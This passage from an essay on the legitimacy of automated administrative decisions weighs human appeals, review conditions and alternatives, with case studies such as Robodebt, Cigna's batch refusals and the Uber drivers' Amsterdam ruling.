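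More recent experiments support his pessimism. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received AI recommendations about hiring and lending. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with and without simulated AI advice. They chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice, but when the AI strongly favored one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

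Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

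None of these people was hearing an appeal. An appellant says that the machine got it wrong and gives reasons, which may make a reviewer more willing to disagree with it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an encouraging case from real work. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other information about the family.

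A reviewer needs time to make such a comparison. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system to flag mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so it hardly matters whether these doctors were inclined to trust the machine.

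The problem also arises with human decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

A reviewer who can't properly review a decision may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how responsibility falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the person in Elish's account absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes,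 although years of automation had given them less practice in flying by hand and the system had handed control back to them at the most difficult moment.

A Cigna doctor whose name appears on a refusal may get the same treatment, as may an appeals officer with a target of fifty files a day. The person refused has someone to be angry with, as Vallor and Vierkant want, but cannot reach the managers who set the target.

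### The drivers and the office in Kraków

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a review like this counts. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud. If a machine alone had made those decisions, European data protection law entitled the drivers to an explanation of how it reached them. Uber said that employees in its risk team in Kraków had investigated and decided each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

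The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had done. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to explain their side in person. On the evidence it had, the court concluded that the human contribution had been little more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated.

This is a good test because a company can't pass it just by employing someone to click "confirm", a practice Chen and colleagues call human-washing. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, since Uber can find out what happened in an office in Kraków and a driver in London can't. The test doesn't cover what happens after a genuine review, when the reviewer has found for the person and the institution has to respond.

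### How Robodebt survived its appeals

The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals was independent of the welfare department and could set debts aside. It did so hundreds of times, but the scheme continued.

Entitlement to Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The department had long compared the income people declared with the annual figures their employers gave the tax office, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so most suspicious cases a year. Under Robodebt, staff no longer investigated. When the figures differed, the department sent the person a letter telling her to explain the difference online. If she didn't answer, or didn't satisfy the department, a program spread her income evenly over the period her employer had reported. It then worked out what she should have received, raised a debt for the overpayment and usually added a 10% penalty. By late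 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the other 13 fortnights and claims benefits. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight, including those when she truthfully declared nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid. By 27 January 2017, according to barnoldlaw, the department had raised debts in this way against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

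The people working for the department were in a poor position to catch these mistakes. A Centrelink employee told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The minister's office called the claims incorrect. The Royal Commission, as quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, treats the fact that the department later introduced a manual check as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

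Someone who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Emilios Kyrou, the judge who headed the tribunal when the reforms were before parliament, recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) that its first tier questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. It accepted averaging in about 114 others. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, held that the method was unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions that left two of his questions unanswered, and didn't attend.

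The department decided it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling, but it kept averaging other people's incomes and didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. First-tier decisions were not public, so the next claimant couldn't know that someone had won with the same argument. An appeal to the second tier would usually have produced a published decision. In May 2018 an official advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Successful claimants got relief, but the department avoided a public ruling that might have helped everyone else.

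The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, might have exposed the problem in 2017. But the department responsible for social policy withheld 2014 legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman pressed for the advice, officials handed it over with a false account of how the scheme had since changed.

Litigation in open court finally stopped Robodebt. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the department reduced her debt to zero, leaving no debt for the court to rule on. A second client, Deanna Amato, continued with her case. After its Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt, the government conceded her case in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and ended the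 scheme in 2020. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly 900 people for every tribunal decision that had questioned averaging.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, and that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions with important legal conclusions. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal with a new one that must publish such decisions and report systemic problems to ministers, and can compel a department to attend. Kyrou thinks these powers would have forced action on Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling by offering to settle the case.

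## When does a human appeal channel make automated decisions legitimate?

The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals set aside hundreds of debts while the department kept raising more by the same method. That appeal system failed, but a better one might satisfy premise 1, which allows someone other than the first decider to hear and answer a person's reasons. Suppose the benefits agency keeps the date check and hires an appeals officer. If that is enough to make its decisions legitimate, the argument against automated decisions shows only that agencies should hire good appeals officers.

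### Taking the decision on

Suppose the woman appeals, and the officer reads her hospital letter and upholds the refusal. The decision is now his as well as the program's. If she asks him why, he can't reply that the program counted the days, because he had the power to decide otherwise. But somebody must also answer for the weeks before he looked at her file, and for the decisions about people who never appealed.

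The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2025) thinks that taking responsibility may be a "normative power", like promising, which lets people acquire a duty just by declaring that they accept it. The duty is answerability. Someone who takes it on owes an explanation to those entitled to ask for one, and may also have to apologise and try to stop the same harm happening again.

This is different from accepting blame, because a person can have a duty to explain without being at fault. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener replies that blame fits only people who are at fault. A commander who took every care doesn't become blameworthy by volunteering, and a careless one deserves blame whether or not she volunteered.

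Kiener borrows from David Owens's theory of promises, which holds that a promise gives its recipient control over the promiser's duty, since she can insist on it or release him from it. People harmed by a machine have a similar interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding for themselves whether to let the matter drop. But the interest alone doesn't create a duty to explain; someone has to take that duty on. A man may badly want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige the neighbour to do it.

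The account fits accurate machines better than Vallor and Vierkant's does, because it requires only a harm, not a mistake. The woman lost her income even though the date check counted correctly.

But Kiener thinks only people involved in developing or using the system can take answerability, because a stranger who claimed responsibility might seem to be insulting the victim or shielding somebody else. The appeals officer had no part in stopping the woman's payments. The head of the agency did, since she chose the program, but she has never seen the file. It makes most sense for the head to answer for the rule and for using a program to enforce it, and for the officer to answer for upholding the result in this case. Kiener allows that an institution could make answerability a condition of holding an office. The agency should do that, because the head might otherwise never volunteer.

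One could object that there is no responsibility gap to fill, because people at the agency chose the rule and the program and so already owe the woman an explanation. Kiener himself argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the trouble with AI is better described as an abundance of responsibility than as a gap. On that view, a declaration by the agency head creates little new responsibility, but it tells the woman whom to write to. That is still useful if the agency and the contractor would otherwise send her to each other.

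Another objection applies mainly to the language model at the third agency. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, assertions, promises and orders create commitments between particular people, and these commitments are missing when a chatbot produces the words, even if we treat it as somebody's proxy. If so, the officer can't later become the person who told the woman that the rule made no provision for hospital stays. But he can write her his own letter and stand by it. The objection is stronger against an agency head who claims to stand behind ten thousand letters she hasn't read. She can make the agency legally liable for their contents, but she hasn't told the claimants anything herself.

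### People who never appeal

A right of appeal can help people who never use it. A tenant who has never been to court still benefits from her right to go there, because her landlord knows that she could. Similarly, managers who expect to defend a deadline to an appeals officer have a reason to ask in advance how it will affect people in hospital. On Humphries's view, recognition respect consists mostly in having the standing to call the agency to account, and a claimant has that standing whether or not she uses it.

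A tenant's right to appeal restrains her landlord only if she could really use it. If he knows that she can't afford a lawyer and will never find a free one, the right doesn't restrain him much.

Appeals also direct human attention to the cases where people ask for it. Suppose the agency stops 10,000 benefits a month and has 20 officers who each work 150 hours, or 3,000 hours in total. If they reviewed every case, they would have 18 minutes for each. If they reviewed only appeals, and 1,000 people appealed, they would have three hours for each. In that time, an officer could read the hospital letter, telephone the sister and look up why the agency adopted the deadline. The comparison assumes that the people who appeal are the ones who most need attention, and the low appeal rates in American health insurance give some reason to doubt that.

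### Empathy without a decision

Cary Coglianese argues that American administrative law could accommodate an automated government with few changes. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that his thermometer is accurate, but he needn't explain how it works, and Coglianese thinks courts could treat a well-tested algorithm in much the same way. He expects that people may one day demand decisions by machines, but he thinks an automated government might lack empathy. He points out that the *Eldridge* test gives almost no weight to listening or concern, so a cheap and accurate program would pass it easily.

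He proposes a "right to human empathy" instead of a right to a human decision. Courts could require agencies to give people who face serious losses extra contact with a human, who would listen and offer help, while the program went on deciding. He has good reason to be wary of handing the decisions back to humans. A 2011 study of the 15 busiest judges in one US Social Security office found that some granted fewer than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%. He also thinks automation could free staff to talk to people. By one estimate, US federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with anyone outside their agencies.

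A sympathetic official could do a lot for the woman, perhaps by finding a disability law that protects her or helping her collect evidence for an appeal. But if the program's decision is final, he cannot change the result, just as Vallor and Vierkant's airline desk agent could not. Compassion also differs from the recognition that premise 2 requires, because an official can feel sorry for a claimant without thinking that she is entitled to object. Coglianese's proposal would therefore be a useful supplement to an appeal, but it could not adequately replace one.

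### What an appeal leaves out

The woman's payments stop in April, and her appeal may take until the summer. If she wins, the agency can pay what it owes her, but it can't undo an eviction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stopped someone's welfare payments. It declined to extend this to disability benefits in *Eldridge*, partly because people qualified for those whether or not they were poor. The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view in a case about automated analysis of phone and location data. The court held that because any such analysis makes some mistakes, a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

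An appeal also gives the work to the person who has just been harmed. The woman has come out of hospital with a disability and no income, and now has to write a submission. The appeal will have its own deadline, which she may miss too if she goes back into hospital.

AI might help her. Caputo suggests that a system that explains an agency's decisions could also tell claimants what evidence would strengthen their case, what steps to take and by when. People who can't afford a lawyer would gain the most. He adds that the agency must not be able to tune the explanations to discourage appeals, which is also a danger with letters written by humans. He would also limit the system to information about the process, because advising someone whether to appeal may count as practising law without a licence.

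Help with paperwork doesn't reach people who don't know that anything went wrong. The discussion paper *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) attaches a 2023 blueprint for regulating algorithms at work, which Adams-Prassl wrote with four colleagues. They point out that a pattern of errors may be visible only to someone who can see many cases together. A rejected job applicant doesn't know who else the system rejected. The loss to each person may also be too small to justify the effort of a challenge, even if the total is large. An employer can also settle with the few people who do complain and leave the system as it was, much as the Australian department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero.

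The agency could address all of these problems by continuing to pay people while they appeal, helping them with the forms, and letting charities bring cases for whole groups. These reforms would not answer the remaining objection, that an agency which processes everybody by machine, and sends a person only when someone insists, just responds to pressure and doesn't recognise its claimants at all.

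Whether an appeal channel fails the people who don't use it depends on what recognition involves. On Susienka's view, even a good channel fails them, because no human bears the moral weight of refusing them. Darwall ties respect to people's standing to hold others to account, which they can choose whether to do. An agency that is ready to answer anyone who asks has not slighted the people who didn't ask, any more than a doctor slights a patient who has no questions. Darwall's view seems better for a late form. Most people whose payments stop after they have found work would not want an official to contemplate what it means for their lives. Susienka's view is more convincing for prison sentences, where it would be strange for a judge to consider the defendant only if he complained.

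### Before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reached a harsher verdict on the right that European law grants in Article 22 of the GDPR. He examined the purposes that people have given for it, from accurate decisions to the protection of individual dignity, and concluded that it "has failed on all counts". He would move the law's attention from human decisions to human agency, and to human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". (A "human in the loop" takes part in each decision as the system makes it.)

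The 2023 blueprint explains what these phrases mean for employees, and they are easily adapted to the woman's case. Humans *before* the loop are those the agency must inform and consult when it chooses and sets up a system. A panel of disabled claimants would probably have asked about hospital stays early on. Humans *above* the loop regularly review the system's effects, once a year in the blueprint. They could have counted how many late forms came from hospital patients.

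Humans *after* the loop review individual decisions. The blueprint would entitle a worker to a written explanation, a discussion with a competent person with authority to act, a human review, and a correction if the facts or reasons were wrong or unlawful. It also covers systems that use inappropriate criteria or can't do what they are meant to do. That goes further than most rights of appeal, because a worker could win by showing that the method was bad, even if the system applied it perfectly.

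Adams-Prassl opposes a general ban on fully automated decisions but would keep human review on appeal. He and his colleagues argue that if the law requires a human in a large share of decisions, people will probably come to rubber-stamp them routinely. They would therefore require a human decision only in one especially harmful case, dismissal from a job. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is somewhat broader and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account.

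Losing a disability benefit can be as serious as losing a job, so one could extend the ban to it. But the clerk with the rule book would then decide the woman's case, and he would stop her payments too. A talk announced by OxTalks similarly suggests that broader principles of justice may often be a better way to achieve what people want from an individual right to a human decision. A fairer deadline would certainly have helped her more than having a human enforce the one she faced.

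### When the rule is the problem

If the appeals officer has to apply the same 28-day rule, he can check the postmark and count the days again. He can't properly consider the objection that the rule should not apply to someone in hospital, because it could not affect his decision. Even if he is independent, prompt and kind, he can do no more with her objection than the automated date check could. An ordinary appeal can answer most of premise 1 for decisions that depend on a prediction or a disputed fact, but for rule-based judgement it answers only complaints about errors.

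Now suppose the officer is allowed to excuse a late form for good cause. He asks the woman why nobody told the agency she was ill. She explains that her sister put the envelopes on a table unopened. He accepts this, restores the benefit from the date it stopped, and writes down why.

An appeal channel can treat people in the same situation unequally. If 40 claimants a year miss the deadline because they are in hospital, and 12 of them appeal and nine win, then nine get their money and 31 don't. The strict rule treated all 40 alike, but it was too harsh on every one of them. The result with appeals is less equal but better, since nobody is worse off than before and nine people are no longer wronged. It would be odd to take the money back from those nine for the sake of equality. But the other 31, who could already complain that the rule was too harsh, can now also complain that the agency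 excuses people who write good letters.

The agency can reduce this unfairness by reviewing the rule whenever it grants an exception. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says a credible second look needs remedies that fix rules as well as outcomes. He also wants important rule-sets to include a public statement of who may depart from them, how, and with what justification. In the woman's case, the officer would publish his decision without her name, the agency would add a hospital clause, and someone would go back through the files for the other 31.

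Some agencies will not want their officers to make exceptions, perhaps because they doubt the officers would be consistent. They could instead let the officer refer the question to whoever controls the rule. He would report that the deadline seems to defeat its own purpose for hospital patients, and payments would continue until he received a reply. Abiri similarly proposes letting people petition for changes to the rules, with a duty to respond. The reply to the officer would apply to every hospital patient, so referral preserves equal treatment better than individual exceptions do. But it is slower, and it suits common situations better than unusual ones. A general reply about hospital patients might not cover a claimant who missed the deadline because she was giving evidence at a murder trial.

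Neither arrangement guarantees that the woman wins. The managers might reply that they had thought about patients, but that checking medical excuses would cost more than it saved, so they let anyone ask for more time with a one-minute phone call. She may think this a poor argument, because it can be hard to find a phone in an emergency ward. But the managers would have answered her objection, and she could argue with their answer, which she couldn't do with the rule book.

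### What an adequate appeal needs

An appeal would have to meet seven conditions to give the woman both the hearing that premise 1 requires and the recognition that premise 2 requires.

| Condition | What it means for the woman | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency tells her that a program stopped her benefit, and where and by when to appeal | Premise 1: she can't give reasons to someone she doesn't know exists |
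| Access to the record | She sees the dates, the rule and what the agency says the rule is for | Premise 1: her reasons have to meet the agency's reasons |
| Independence | The officer didn't write the rule and has no savings target | Premise 1: he must be free to weigh what she says |
| Power to reverse | He can restore her payments, including the missed ones | Premise 1: otherwise the hearing is a formality |
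| Power to depart from the rule or report it | He can excuse the late form, or make the managers respond | Premise 1, for objections to the rule itself |
| Reasons from a named person | He signs a letter that replies to her argument | Premise 1's demand for an answer, and premise 2 |
| Suspension of the harm | Her payments continue while he decides | Premise 1: she needs a real chance to argue. Premise 2: the agency treats her objection as a live question |

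A person who appeals a decision must have access to the record of her own case. As Huang and Grote note, the information that justifies using a model on a whole population can be very different from what one person needs to understand a decision about her. Knowing that a risk score is right 92% of the time doesn't help someone who thinks her score is among the 8% that are wrong.

The table includes a named person because of Kiener's argument. A signature shows who has taken on the duty to explain, but it can also make the officer easy to blame. The agency should therefore ask for it only if the officer has the time and powers listed in the rest of the table. European data protection regulators similarly say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

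Suspending a decision during an appeal is the most expensive condition, because it gives people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal. Suppose 400 people appeal in a month, 250 of whom no longer qualify, and the benefit is $800 a month. If appeals take two months, the agency pays those 250 people $400,000 that it didn't owe them. It also spares the other 150 people two months without an income. The agency can avoid most of the cost by deciding appeals faster. If they take two weeks, the cost falls to roughly $100,000.

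Premise 3 explains why a person, rather than a second program, should hear the appeal, but it doesn't require people to do everything in the table. A program can send the notice, copy the file and continue the payments, probably more reliably than a clerk. Only the weighing, the answering and the recognition need a human, and someone who rejects premise 3 might let a language model do some of the weighing.

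Appeals against small decisions can have weaker safeguards. Stewart would give people more access to evidence when more is at stake, and the same seems right for the other conditions. A customer refused a ten-euro phone contract needs to know why and whom to ask, but the company need not supply a phone while it reviews the refusal.

Even a perfect appeal does not resolve the complaint that the decision-maker had no right to decide. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. He argues that such procedures can help to legitimate how a platform uses its power over speech, but not why it should have that power. He is writing about whether the public accepts the platform's authority, but the point also holds for moral legitimacy, at least on theories that require authorisation. The benefits agency presumably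 has statutory authority, but a contractor that set the threshold for a risk score without permission could not acquire the right to do so by offering excellent appeals.

### Humans first

An agency could also reverse the order and have officials make the decisions while a program checks them. The official would talk to every claimant before stopping a payment, so nobody would lose money before being heard or have to insist on seeing a person. Susienka could accept this arrangement more easily than an appeal. The program would compare each decision with colleagues' decisions in similar cases and send the unusual ones to a senior official. If nine officials in ten excuse hospital patients, a decision not to excuse the woman would be reviewed without her having to do anything.

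The program can show only that a decision is unusual, and the unusual official may be right. If most officials are harsh, the program will flag the generous ones. An agency that wanted to save money could run it only on approvals. Officials may also learn what the program flags and change their decisions to match, so the claimant would be talking to a person who is trying to guess what the program will flag. And if the program can overrule the official, premise 1 fails again, since the person who heard the claimant's reasons no longer controls the result. A flag should therefore only send the case to another human, and the record should show what the program flagged and what the official did about it.

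The main cost is staff. At half an hour each, 10,000 conversations a month take 5,000 hours, so the agency would need 34 officers instead of the current 20. The conversations would also bring back some of the variation between officials that Coglianese worries about, although the check would catch part of it.

Claimants could also be allowed to opt out of the automated decision and have a human decide from the start. Wang and colleagues call an appeal a form of "voice" and an opt-out a form of "exit", terms they take from the economist Albert Hirschman. An opt-out avoids the wait for an appeal, but a claimant has to use it before she knows whether she will need it. When the form went out on 2 March, the woman had no reason to think that 28 days would be too few.

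The agency could get much of the benefit of putting humans first by letting the program continue payments on its own but requiring an official to approve each refusal before it took effect. With 20 officials and 10,000 refusals a month, the official handling the woman's file would have 18 minutes for it. That is little enough time to tempt him to approve whatever the program proposed, but he could still make a phone call. On 31 March, the day after the deadline, her sister could have told him which hospital she was in.
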